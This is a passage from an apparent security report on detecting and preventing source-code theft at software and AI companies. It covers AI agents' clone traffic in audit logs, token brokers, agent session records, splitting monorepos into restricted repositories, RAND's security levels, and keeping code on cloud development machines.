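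The figures differ partly because many agents are hard to recognize. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests, can count Copilot, Jules and Devin exactly because they work through their own bots or workflows. It has to estimate the numbers for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex from code changes that credit them. Companies have the same difficulty recognizing agents in their own logs, and reads are harder to attribute than changes because a clone has no message that could credit an agent.

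The most detailed public account of repository reads is Thompson and Esponda's *20× the CI traffic without getting slower*, which reports that AI agents increased Datadog's Git traffic about tenfold. Datadog built an internal mirror, a set of servers that copy repositories from GitHub and serve them to build jobs. The mirror handles more than 100 million requests a week for about 5,500 repositories. Its traffic grew twentyfold in four months, but Datadog was still moving repositories onto it, so this figure overstates the growth in agents' reads.

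Thompson and Esponda also found that internal services, developer tools and AI agents were constantly cloning whole repositories to read one file or look up one commit. They treat this as a waste of computing power, but it is a security problem too, because each program receives far more code than its task requires. With the mirror in place, GitHub's log presumably shows only the mirror's fetches, so Datadog's investigators would need the mirror's logs to find out which build job copied what.

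Other companies may have a different mix of traffic. *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026) reports a "significant rise" in requests from agents at GitLab, without giving a number, and says that simultaneous fetches by build jobs often overwhelm GitLab's servers. Martí's *Git at any scale*, an article from the AI coding company Cursor, also emphasizes the load that build systems put on large monorepos. It finds that agents often create vast numbers of small repositories instead, many of them throwaway.

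Plans for future growth are a poor guide to current traffic. GitHub (2026) decided by February that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale, mainly because of agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* used GitHub's data to put the actual rise in load at about 3.5 times over two years. Growth has been fast since then. In October, Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reported 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. None of these figures gives the share of clones that agents make, so defenders have to measure it in their own company's logs.

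### How machine traffic hides a theft

Suppose an engineer clones about two new repositories a week by hand, and her AI agent uses her token to clone others for its tasks. The table shows six invented weeks and what the log would record if she also stole 12 repositories each week.

| Week | Cloned by hand | Cloned by the agent | Total in the log | Total with 12 stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
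| 2 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 24 |

Without the agent, her normal total never exceeds three, and the thefts would raise it to at least 13 every week. With the agent, her normal total ranges from 3 to 24, and the totals for four of the six weeks with thefts fall within that range.

The agent also causes false alarms. With the allowance of five and threshold of 50 used earlier, CUSUM would flag the innocent engineer in week 8 if the pattern repeated. Raising the allowance to 15 would prevent this, but she could then steal about ten repositories a week and keep her average total the same by using the agent less.

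A machine's own credential creates a different problem, because the machine may already access every repository in its normal work. Uber's service for finding code changes that skipped review processes 10,000 to 20,000 events an hour across about 9,000 repositories. If a similar service fetched code once per event, a thief with its credential could copy all 9,000 repositories in a day and add only 2% to 4% to that day's traffic. The number of different repositories the service accessed might not change.

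Machines are more predictable than people. Every clone by a build account should correspond to a job, so a company can compare the clones in its log with the build system's list of jobs and investigate any without a match. It can also look for full clones by a service that normally only fetches, or for copies of repositories that nobody has built in months. These checks work at any volume, although a thief who can start build jobs could evade the first.

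### Separate identities and baselines

If the agent in the example had its own account, the engineer's clones would go back to about two a week, and 12 repositories she stole by hand would stand out again. If she told the agent to copy them instead, its clones would rise from an average of 10 a week to 22, which would be harder to notice because its activity is so uneven.

An engineer can read whatever her AI agent copies, so a company should keep separate baselines for their two accounts but combine them when it measures how much of a sensitive system she has collected. If she has cloned 12 of the system's 40 repositories and her agent has cloned another 10, she has 22, which is more than half the system, even though neither account has reached half by itself.

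GitLab gives many of its agents a composite identity, a single token that combines the agent's service account with the person who started it. The agent can access a project only if both the service account and the person can. If the person can read 300 projects, including 30 of the 40 that the service account belongs to, the agent can read only those 30. This prevents engineers from using an agent to read code they can't access themselves.

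The protection weakens as a company turns the agent on in more projects, because the service account joins each one. An agent can also reach a shared project where the person has never used it. GitLab excludes its chat assistant and scheduled agents from the scheme. Scheduled agents run without a human user and are limited only by their service account's role, so one that belongs to many projects is another machine credential with broad access.

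### Short-lived credentials and token brokers

A token broker is an internal service that holds a powerful credential so that other programs don't have to. A build job proves to the broker which repository it is working on. The broker then checks the company's rules and issues a short-lived token that works only for the repositories the job needs. After the May theft, which was apparently carried out through a bot account, Grafana Labs kept code changes frozen in each repository until that repository switched to a broker.

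Such a token would probably have made the theft much harder. The attackers began copying about 66 hours after the malware leaked the credentials, when a one-hour token would already have expired. They would have needed a new token from a machine they still controlled, or access to the broker itself, which a company has to guard especially well.

A broker can also help with detection if it records the fingerprint of every token it issues. An analyst can then compare these with the fingerprints in GitHub's log and find clones made with any other credential. However, rules based on a token's past behaviour, such as Elastic's 14-day rules, stop working when every job gets a new token. The company has to keep a baseline for each program or type of job instead, as Datadog's security researchers suggest for program names.

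Some programs don't need to clone at all. Uber replaced many of its separate repository copies with a central service called GitFarm. A gateway checks whether a program may use the repository, and GitFarm then runs the Git commands in a temporary container with that program's rights. Sessions last at most five minutes. Datadog lets programs request a single file, which takes at most tens of milliseconds, whereas even a shallow clone of a large monorepo takes about 75 seconds.

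Both companies wanted to save time and computing power, but defenders also benefit because fewer machines hold full copies and the remaining clones are easier to check. A program can still read a lot of code through such a service one request at a time, so the service needs its own log. GitFarm's servers also hold a copy of every large repository they support, which makes them an attractive target.

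### Records of agent sessions

The audit log may show that an agent cloned thirty repositories, but not why. A session record can include the engineer's instructions, the model's replies and the tools the agent used. Thirty clones make sense if the engineer asked the agent to replace an outdated library everywhere, but they need an explanation if the engineer asked it to gather everything needed to run the training system elsewhere.

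GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced such records on 2 July. They cover Copilot agents on GitHub's servers, on the command line and in several code editors. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* still lists streaming as a public preview, open only to companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts or use GitHub's option to store data in a chosen region. An enterprise owner must turn it on and choose a destination, which can be the one that receives the audit log. A company can also request records through the API, but only for the last 48 hours.

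Each record contains a request or a response, the time and the user's identifier. GitHub cuts off text that would exceed 1 MB. GitHub's list of fields includes no repository name or session identifier, so an analyst may have to search the text or match the user and the time to connect a session to a clone.

GitLab's AI audit events are in beta. *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types, including the start of a session and each use of a tool, available to Ultimate customers who run GitLab themselves or use its dedicated hosting. Separate events record an agent's API requests but not its clones. For clones, GitLab directs investigators to the build job's log, which shows the commands the agent ran.

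Copilot's session records don't include activity from a short script, or from another company's agent that an engineer runs on a laptop. For the agents the records do cover, GitHub recommends watching the number of sessions per user per day, since a sudden rise may mean that someone has taken over the account.

The records can also become another copy of the code. GitHub warns that its optional telemetry, which Copilot programs on employees' machines send as a separate feed, can include source code and file contents. A company can limit that feed to the Copilot account, the computer's user account and the machine's name, which is enough to link an agent to a laptop. If it stores full sessions, it should restrict and log access to them as carefully as access to the repositories.

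## One shared repository or many restricted ones

An engineer's AI agent, or a thief with her token, can copy only the code that her account can access. A company can reduce that access by dividing its code into restricted repositories. Several of the largest software companies have instead opened most of their code to every engineer, for reasons that defenders have to take seriously.

### The case for open code

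Google has the best-documented monorepo. Potvin and Levenberg's *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016) reports that more than 25,000 developers, 95% of the company's total, shared about two billion lines of source code. Google built its own version control system, Piper, because it found no product that worked at this scale.

Shared code saves a lot of duplicated work because teams can use libraries that other teams have already written. Whoever improves a library can also update every program that depends on it in the same change. With separate repositories, a program may need two libraries that require different versions of a third, and then nobody can build it. Google mostly avoided this problem by keeping a single current version of everything.

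Specialists could also make changes for the whole company. Google's compiler team saw how every team used each programming language, so it could test a new compiler on all the code before releasing it. It released more than 20 C++ compilers a year. Between 2014 and 2015, the team tuned the default settings centrally, which more than halved the processor time that Java programs spent clearing unused memory.

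A shared repository also makes debugging easier. An engineer whose program fails inside another team's library can read the library and look for the fault instead of waiting for its owners. After the compiler team found one mistake, it could search the whole repository for similar ones and fix them. Shared access also makes the company's software more secure, because a flaw can survive for years in code that only a few people can see.

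Piper let administrators set permissions on individual files, and Google used this to restrict important configuration and algorithms critical to its business. All full-time engineers could see over 99% of the files, but the repository held about a billion files of all kinds, so several million could have been restricted. Piper also logged every read. If somebody committed sensitive data by mistake, administrators could delete the file and check who had opened it.

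Potvin and Levenberg recommend a monorepo for companies with an open culture and warn that it would not work well where teams hide large parts of their code from one another.

Companies still use this approach. *How Google Manages Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Monorepo* (Bhayani, 2026) describes Google's code as a single repository, and Meta (2022) described one of its own with tens of millions of files. The 99% figure, however, predates almost all of Google's work on large language models, and the company may well restrict a larger share of its code today.

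### Why Git cannot hide a folder

A company that keeps its monorepo in Git can't set file permissions the way Google does. In *Question*, Hu (2022) asked the Git developers' mailing list how to stop some users from downloading certain folders. Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason, one of the developers, replied, "There isn't a way to do this in git".

Folder permissions are hard to enforce in Git because of how it stores code. Git saves each version of a file or folder as an object, with an identifier computed from its contents, and a Git program requests objects by identifier rather than by location. If a public folder and a secret folder contain identical settings files, Git stores one object for both. Before sending an object, a server that enforced folder permissions would have to find everywhere the object appears in every version of the code and check whether the user may see any of those places.

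Google has tried something similar in Gerrit, its code review system for Git, which can restrict who reads each branch. Emily Shaffer, a Google engineer whom Hu quotes, wrote that the company's attempts to set different permissions within one Git repository had caused only pain. Nienhuys (2022), the manager of the Gerrit team, corrected some of Shaffer's details but agreed that the team wished nobody had added the feature.

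Git's sparse checkout and partial clone features save time and space but don't restrict access. GitHub's *Bring your monorepo down to size with sparse-checkout* describes the first, which shows engineers only the folders they care about. A partial clone leaves some files on the server until the engineer needs them. In both cases the user chooses what to leave out. If an engineer with a partial clone runs a command that needs a missing file, Git downloads it automatically, even from a folder the company would rather keep private.

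Git's manual advises keeping private data in a separate repository. It also warns against relying on namespaces, which make one repository look like several, because a user who can read one namespace may be able to get data from the others.

Git submodules let separate repositories work together by linking one repository to a particular version of another. Everyone can see that the main project uses version 41 of the restricted optimizer, but only people with access to the optimizer's repository can download it. Hu found submodules too complicated, and engineers who use them have to keep the versions in sync.

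Centralized systems such as Perforce don't have this problem. Sink explains in *Path-Based Access Control* that their server is involved in every attempt to read the repository, so it can check the path each time. An example in Perforce's *Setting protections with p4 protect* limits one user to reading a single project folder. Unity's version control system can also block users from downloading chosen folders.

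Nienhuys points out that a company has to enforce a repository's permissions in code search, the code browser and the output of automated builds, as well as on the repository itself. If the search tool indexes everything and shows matching lines to anyone, an engineer can read restricted code without accessing the repository.

### What a boundary adds to the log

In a Git monorepo, every engineer already has a clone of all the code and keeps it current with routine fetches, so someone can steal the code without adding anything to the log. Detectors based on the engineer's history also have no signal, because there is no unfamiliar repository to open.

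If the company keeps its code in separate repositories, an engineer who wants another team's code first has to ask for it. The request normally includes a reason, and the code's owner approves or refuses it. If the owner approves, the platform logs the new permission and then the clone. An analyst therefore has up to three records of one event. The audit log entry for the clone doesn't include a reason, but the analyst can take the reason from the request and check it with the engineer's manager.

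GitHub also keeps the record of the new permission for 180 days, far longer than it keeps the clone event. A company that never set up a log stream could still find out in May that an engineer got access to the training code in January, but it could no longer tell whether the engineer had cloned it.

Refusals can also help detect bulk cloning, but only if they are recorded. A refused access request leaves a ticket, but a failed clone may not be logged, so a company should try one from an account without access and check the log. One failed attempt means little, since engineers follow old links and run outdated scripts. A series of failures across several restricted repositories is worth investigating.

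| How the company stores its code | Smallest part it can restrict | Likely records when an engineer collects another team's code |
|---|---|---|
| Git monorepo | The whole repository | Routine fetches |
| Separate Git repositories | One repository | Request, permission change and clone |
| Central system with path permissions and read logging | One file | Each file read, plus any request for access |

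The last row describes Piper, and Perforce with its optional log enabled. Such a system can keep code widely accessible and still produce good records, because the server logs what each person reads. But Piper handled an average of 500,000 queries a second on working days, mostly from automated builds and tests, so an analyst would first have to separate engineers' queries from the automated ones.

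### One training system in five parts

Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and one system for training AI models. A usable copy of the system must include all five of its parts: data preparation, model design, the software that spreads training over many chips, the later stages of training, and the configuration and build tooling.

If a company with 1,000 engineers keeps its code in an open monorepo, all of them can take a usable copy. If it then moves each of the code's five parts to its own repository, it can give 242 specialists access to one part each. Eight engineers who run the complete system get access to all five parts, and the other 750 get none.

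| | Open to all | Split into five |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who can take a usable copy alone | 1,000 | 8 |
| Engineers who can read at least one part | 1,000 | 250 |
| Chance that one randomly stolen account can reach all five parts | 100% | 0.8% |
| Chance that it can reach at least one part | 100% | 25% |

Splitting the repository helps against outsiders even if nobody notices the theft. It still leaves eight employees whose access the company can't reduce. The company can monitor their eight machines closely for outgoing data, which would be much harder with 1,000.

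The specialists will sometimes need each other's code, and so will a few of the other engineers. The next table shows a hypothetical three-month example.

| Further parts requested | Specialists | Other engineers | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 700 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| 2 | 22 | 5 | 54 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 242 | 750 | 195 |

The 195 requests come to about three per working day. At 15 minutes each, they take up 49 hours of the code owners' time in three months. Engineers lose more time waiting for answers. If each request holds up an engineer for a full day, the company loses 195 days of work, about as much as three engineers do in that time. Owners can prevent most of this loss by answering within an hour.

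A specialist who wants to steal the whole system has to obtain four more parts. Only two innocent specialists asked for that many, so an analyst would have three people to investigate. In the monorepo, the same thief would have looked like the other 999 engineers.

The thief can take longer, though. Suppose the 70 specialists who each asked for one part ask for a different one every three months. After a year all 70 have the complete system, but none of them made more than one request in a quarter, so the quarterly figures will not help identify any thief among them.

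Permissions that expire only partly solve this problem, because removing someone's access doesn't delete the clone on their laptop. The company therefore has to count the parts each person has ever copied, as with the share of a sensitive system described earlier. It could then review every request that would give someone a fourth part. In the first three months, that would have meant reviewing eight people. Owners can also keep the count down by answering a question or making the change themselves instead of granting access.

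Splitting a repository does not stop specialists from stealing their own part, which may contain the one method a competitor wants. Five specialists from different teams could also pool their parts, but each additional person increases the risk that somebody reports the plan.

### RAND's five levels

The most detailed public advice on restricting training methods comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. RAND's 2024 report on AI security defined five security levels for protecting model weights, each designed to resist a more capable attacker than the last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends these levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. This knowledge can be in source code, but also in documents, conversations and people's memories.

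The table shows how the rules on sharing tighten. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rule for sharing training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No special rule; any employee who can log in may read them |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of approved people, enforced by software; the company monitors what passes between them |
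| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people approve a transfer |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate buildings; nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once |

RAND first includes insider threats at level 3, so a company that relies on managers' discretion, as at level 2, has less protection than RAND considers necessary against an employee who steals code.

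Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe behaves with different kinds of data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2 she gets a summary, which is all she needs. At level 3 someone approved for the recipe's compartment writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the recipe's compartment and hers have never exchanged anything.

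They argue that the pattern of requests becomes a signal at this point, because a person who tries to collect material from several compartments will stand out. The five-part system example supports this when the thief is in a hurry. An alert on a first transfer would be less useful by itself, because every honest collaboration between two teams also starts with a first transfer.

Level 3 also includes a measure meant to stop anyone from taking a usable copy. The build system assembles the sensitive parts only when a particular job runs and deletes the assembled version afterwards, so an engineer can run the complete training system without being able to read all of it. This makes the build system's own credentials more valuable to an attacker, and the company has to keep source code out of the logs and error messages that the engineer sees.

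Restricted repositories protect large systems better than small ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorize. But some of the most valuable advances are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. They give the example of the attention mechanism, the central idea of today's language models. Repository permissions can't prevent an employee from describing such an idea to an outsider.

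RAND based the levels on expert judgement rather than on tests at real companies. It consulted 20 specialists, mostly in security, and lists only one under AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the attacks than how the levels would affect researchers' work. RAND also lets each company decide which level its methods deserve, and gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2.

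### What AI developers promise and what they do

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided its work into compartments. According to The Decoder, employees could access only the projects they were cleared for, a practice known as "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the newspaper's account, including the details of the tents, to several unnamed people close to the company. According to Design & Reuse, OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing in security and privacy and that the changes were not a response to any single incident. A rule about who may discuss a project doesn't show who can clone its code.

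Hacktron AI's break-in of June 2026 provides a little evidence about how OpenAI restricts access to its repositories. One employee's account was enough to reach code that reportedly contained algorithmic secrets, but the employee may have had clearance for that project, in which case the access restrictions worked as designed.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a safety policy that covers security. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and includes risk reports, rules for external review and a roadmap of safety goals.

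In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These powers are a check on what the company publishes about risk, but a favourable review wouldn't necessarily establish which engineers can read the training code.

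Court papers give firmer evidence of what companies do, but only for particular people and dates. Google limited the material Linwei Ding took to employees with a need to know, but his job qualified him for access. Xuechen Li's access at xAI was, by the company's account, so broad that at least one person could probably have taken a usable copy alone.

An outside auditor could replace much of this guesswork with a short test. The auditor would list the repositories that make up the training system, count the accounts that can read all of them, and try to clone one from an account without clearance. A company could publish the count without revealing any code.

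Commercial interest may not be enough to bring this about. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem. Nevo also worked on both RAND reports, so this opinion is not independent of them.

### The cost to research

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. RAND estimates that levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, level 3 noticeably constrains daily work, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company operates.

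Whether to restrict access depends largely on how much the restrictions slow research and how many thefts they prevent. Suppose they slow research by 10%, so that a year's work takes roughly 40 days longer, and suppose a theft would erase a one-year lead. The restrictions are then worthwhile only if they prevent more than one such theft every nine years. If they slow research by 1%, the delay is about four days, and preventing one theft a century is enough. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown at an AI company, and the risk of theft is equally uncertain.

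Restricting repositories may hurt AI research more than ordinary software development. When a training run fails, the cause may be in the data, the model or the software that connects the chips, and an engineer who can read only one of them may not find it. A summary is enough to answer Dr. Chen's question, but it won't help much with a fault nobody understands yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the level 5 rule against working in two compartments especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

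Segmentation can protect a company's training system without restricting most of its code. Google kept the benefits of shared libraries and company-wide changes while hiding up to 1% of its files. Engineers can still use a restricted library in compiled form, without its source code, but they will depend on its owners when it fails.

A tool can carry out company-wide changes where no single engineer has enough access. Google had a tool called Rosie that split a large change into small ones, tested them and sent each to the owners of the code for review. If such a tool could read the restricted parts, engineers wouldn't have to. It would need broad permissions, so the company would have to guard its credential as carefully as a build system's.

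An AI agent that can read all five parts could also help find the cause of a failed training run. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access may reveal restricted material to people who aren't cleared for it. An agent with the same permissions as the engineer who started it avoids this, but it can't read the parts that engineer can't read. The eight engineers with full access could run an agent on all five parts and pass on its conclusions.

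*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the highest security level, also calls for AI data centres to have security rules designed with productivity in mind. Time limits on restrictions would help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give a company an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers them, while others remain valuable for years. A company that reviews its restricted repositories every few months can reopen those whose methods have become public, so its engineers need to make fewer access requests.

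## Keeping source code off engineers' laptops

When an engineer loses permission to read a repository, any clone on their laptop remains. A cloud development environment avoids this by keeping the clone on a machine the company runs, while the laptop only displays the code.

The engineer logs in to a gateway, which checks their identity and may also check that the laptop belongs to the company. The gateway connects them to a remote machine that already has a clone of the repository and the tools to build it. The engineer types on the laptop, but the remote machine saves the files, compiles the program and runs the tests. It also fetches colleagues' changes and sends finished work back to the repository. Some companies then delete the machine, along with its copy of the code.

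None of this prevents the engineer from cloning the same repository to the laptop. To protect the code, the repository server has to refuse clones from everywhere except the remote machines and a few other approved ones, such as build servers. GitHub, Slack and Uber have all described moving their engineers to remote machines, but they did so mainly to save time, and none of them mentions such a rule.

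### What still reaches the laptop

The amount of code that reaches the laptop depends on how the engineer connects.

| Connection | What the laptop receives | How a file could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop | Pictures of the screen | Clipboard or file sharing, unless the company turns them off |
| Editor in a browser | The text of open files | Clipboard or the editor's download command |
| Editor on the laptop, connected over SSH | The text of open files | Clipboard or a file transfer over the same connection |

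Google Cloud advertises Cloud Workstations as a way to reduce theft by not storing source code locally. However, an engineer who uses its browser editor can still download a file by dragging it out of the file list, or by right-clicking it and choosing "Download". Google Cloud's *Help secure the Cloud Workstations API using Chrome Enterprise Premium* explains how to restrict these downloads with a rule in Chrome. Chrome holds each download until it has checked the contents, blocks files that look like source code and alerts the administrators. Customers have to buy a licence for every user and set up the rule themselves.

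The rule applies to downloads in Chrome, so it would not inspect files that an engineer copies through a local editor's SSH connection. Many engineers prefer a local editor. GitHub added SSH access for colleagues who use the text editors Vim and Emacs, and Uber had trouble with slow browser editors at first. According to Uber's *Devpod* (2022), the company also planned to mount the remote machine's drive on engineers' laptops so they could move files easily. That would remove most of the protection against an employee who wants to take the code.

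### Companies that have moved their engineers

Google's developers mostly use Clients in the Cloud (CitC), which shows the whole monorepo as ordinary folders without cloning it and stores only the files a developer changes. According to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, an average workspace contains fewer than ten files. Google also let developers keep workspaces on their local machines. A commenter on Hacker News' *A History of IDEs at Google*, who says they left Google in the mid-2010s, recalls a policy against having monorepo code on laptops. The two accounts could both be true if the local machines were office desktops, but an anonymous comment is weak evidence.

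Slack, the workplace messaging company, says that a fresh clone of its main code took nearly 30 minutes and that running the software slowed engineers' laptops. Slack now keeps a pool of remote machines that regularly fetch the latest code. An engineer types one command to reserve a machine, and the editor on the laptop opens with the remote code in under 90 seconds. The machine shuts down when the engineer finishes or when the branch becomes part of the main code. Slack released a first version in August 2021, and by the end of January 2022 over 90% of its engineers had switched completely.

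GitHub made a similar move to Codespaces, its own product. Its main repository was almost 13 GB, and a new remote machine initially took 45 minutes to set up. GitHub cut this to five minutes, mainly by downloading only recent history at first and preparing the other software overnight (GitHub, 2021). It then reduced the wait to ten seconds by keeping a pool of machines that had already cloned everything.

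| System | Engineers using it | Time to get a machine | Size of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google CitC, 2016 | Over 80% of users of its version control system | Not published | Not published |
| GitHub Codespaces, 2021 | About 600 of 1,000 | 10 seconds | 32 cores, 64 GB of memory |
| Slack, January 2022 | Over 90% | Under 90 seconds | 16 cores, 32 GB |
| Uber Devpod, November 2022 | Over 60% | 2–3 minutes | Up to 48 cores, 96 GB |

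None of the four companies has published a cost per engineer. Slack's costs doubled when it moved to larger machines, but it considered the extra productivity worth it. Uber saves money by shutting down idle environments and moving their disks to cheaper storage, and says it pays much less than it would for a commercial product.

The time saved can be large. In The Changelog's *Coding in the cloud with Codespaces*, GitHub's Cory Wilkerson said that one of the company's best engineers lost about ten hours a month to problems with his laptop setup. If that were typical of GitHub's 1,000 engineers, the company would have been losing 10,000 hours a month. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why are Cloud Development Environments Spiking in Popularity, Now?* argues that a team of four costing $1 million a year should readily spend $10,000 a year to become 10% more efficient. By that reasoning, the productivity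 gain alone could justify the move, even if it prevented no thefts.

### What changes in the logs

Keeping source code on remote machines makes it much easier to tell apart the two engineers who clone the same eleven repositories, one for a new laptop and one for a rival. The honest engineer connects her new laptop to her existing remote machine and has no reason to clone anything. If the thief tries to clone even one repository to his laptop, the server refuses and the attempt triggers an alarm. A company that can't yet refuse such clones can still raise an alarm for each one.

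This alarm doesn't depend on volume, so a thief can't avoid it by working slowly. But it requires a company log that includes refused attempts and the network address behind each clone. GitHub hides that address by default.

The thief can avoid the alarm by using the clones on his remote machine, but he then has to get the code off it. Google Cloud's *Set up security best practices* recommends giving workstations no public internet addresses and sending their web traffic through a proxy, a server that passes on requests and can block, log or decrypt and inspect them. Separate flow logs record the workstations' network connections.

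Traffic records work best for detecting large transfers. If an engineer's connection normally carries 200 MB a day from the remote machine to the laptop, copying a 13 GB repository, about the size of GitHub's, would stand out.

| Time taken | Extra traffic per working day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 13,000 MB | 13,200 MB |
| 20 working days | 650 MB | 850 MB |
| 130 working days (six months) | 100 MB | 300 MB |

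A daily limit of 1,000 MB would catch only the first transfer. A running total like CUSUM could catch the other two if normal traffic is steady. History can make up much of a repository's size, and the thief may not need it. If the current files compress to 500 MB, copying them over six months adds less than 4 MB a day, which no volume alarm is likely to detect.

A record of which files the engineer opened could help detect such a slow theft. Google's server can log reads because CitC requests files from it. At GitHub, each remote machine has its own clone, so the code hosting platform gets no more information about reads than it would if the clone were on a laptop. The company would have to install recording software on the remote machine. That software would log many irrelevant entries, since one text search can open every file in a repository. An analyst would need to know which program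 opened each file to make sense of the log.

An engineer may also be able to switch the recorder off. On Cloud Workstations, the editor runs with full administrator rights inside a container, so an engineer could easily tamper with any recorder in the same container. The company should send the records to separate storage immediately and investigate if they stop. Proxy and flow logs are safer from tampering because the company collects them outside the machine.

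Remote machines can also make it harder to identify the person behind a log entry. A machine in a pool clones the code before anyone reserves the machine, so the log doesn't show which engineer will use that copy. Google's proxy logs identify a workstation by its network address, so an analyst has to use another log to match the address to a developer. Slack and Uber let several engineers work on the same remote machine, while Google advises against sharing one. A company therefore needs to keep records of who used each machine, and when, for as long as it keeps the clone events.

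The buyer still has to arrange for someone to watch these logs. Google Cloud's *Shared security responsibilities* makes the customer responsible for monitoring for incidents. Uber wrote in 2022 that monitoring its remote machines would let it detect malicious behaviour "in theory", but gave no example of a detection.

### Tying access to the machine

Most of the thieves in 2026 used stolen credentials, many of which work from any computer. A company can limit where credentials work by making the server check where each request comes from as well as the credential.

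The simpler check compares the network address with a list of the company's own, but this lets in anything on the company's network, including an infected printer. A stronger check requires a certificate, which can limit access to particular machines. The machine proves its identity by using a private key to answer a challenge from the server. Ideally, the key is held in a security chip that doesn't release it.

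Google Cloud's version of the first approach is VPC Service Controls, which *Configure VPC Service Controls and private clusters* describes as a perimeter that protects services from requests that come from outside it. The perimeter should block a thief who steals a valid credential from a workstation and tries it at home. It covers Google's cloud services, so a company that keeps its repositories elsewhere needs an equivalent check on that platform. The company should confirm that the check applies to access tokens, SSH keys and deploy keys as well as browser logins.

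This might have prevented the thefts at CrowdSec and Grafana Labs, where the attackers copied the code several days after stealing the credentials. Neither company has said where the attackers connected from. The server would have refused connections from the attackers' own computers, but an attacker who still controlled one of the company's machines could have used the credentials from there.

A company can also restrict which devices can reach the remote machines. Google's Chrome guide describes a setting that admits only company-owned devices, so a stolen password alone won't open a workstation. The restriction applies only to users licensed for the product. If an administrator forgets to assign a contractor a licence, that account could be open to any device. Administrators should test for this with an unlicensed account.

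### Malicious code on the remote machine

A poisoned package runs with the engineer's rights on a remote machine, just as it does on a laptop, and can read the clone and any credentials stored there. Editor extensions can run on the remote machine too. Slack lets engineers add their own extensions and scripts, which its system copies to each new machine. Google advises developers to run only trusted code on their workstations, but this is hard to do when a typical program depends on hundreds of packages written by strangers.

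Coder, a company that sells software for running cloud development environments, describes a workspace in a white paper as "trusted but confined". Coder's *Your developers' laptops are the softest target in your security stack* (2026) recommends several restrictions that would help:

- The remote machine can't download from public package stores, only from an internal one whose contents the company has checked.
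- It can connect only to approved internet addresses, so malware can't send stolen data wherever it likes.
- Its credentials expire after an hour.
- The company can delete the machine after each session, which removes any malware on it.

The first two do the most to prevent theft. Deleting the machine at the end of the day is too late to stop an attacker like the one at Trigger.dev, who cloned 73 repositories in three minutes, and an hour is also plenty of time for that. The list of approved addresses usually has to include the code hosting platform, so malware may be able to send the code to a stranger's repository there if the proxy can't distinguish it from the company's.

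Coder also argues that an attacker has nothing to steal if a poisoned package runs, because the source code is never on the laptop. This is true only if the package runs on the laptop. Engineers who develop on a remote machine install their packages there, where the code is.

Central control makes cleaning up easier. A company can correct one template and rebuild every remote machine from it, instead of examining a thousand laptops. Uber updates its machines overnight and can scan their disks while nobody is working. But it lets engineers opt out of automatic updates, so some machines may miss an urgent fix.

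### Screens, outages and exceptions

Anyone who can read code on a screen can photograph it. At 50 lines to a screen, a 500-line method would take ten photographs, and a 30,000-line training pipeline would take 600, which is tedious but possible over a few weeks. A monorepo of 70 million lines, like Uber's largest, would take 1.4 million. Neither the proxy nor the repository would record anything unusual, although a log of file reads would show that the engineer had opened the files.

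Engineers also can't work without a network connection. Uber reported that its cloud provider's availability was capped at 99.5%, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. If outages were equally likely at any time, about ten of those hours would fall within a 2,000-hour working year. Uber hoped to let engineers keep working on their laptops when the remote machine failed, but that requires a copy of the code on the laptop.

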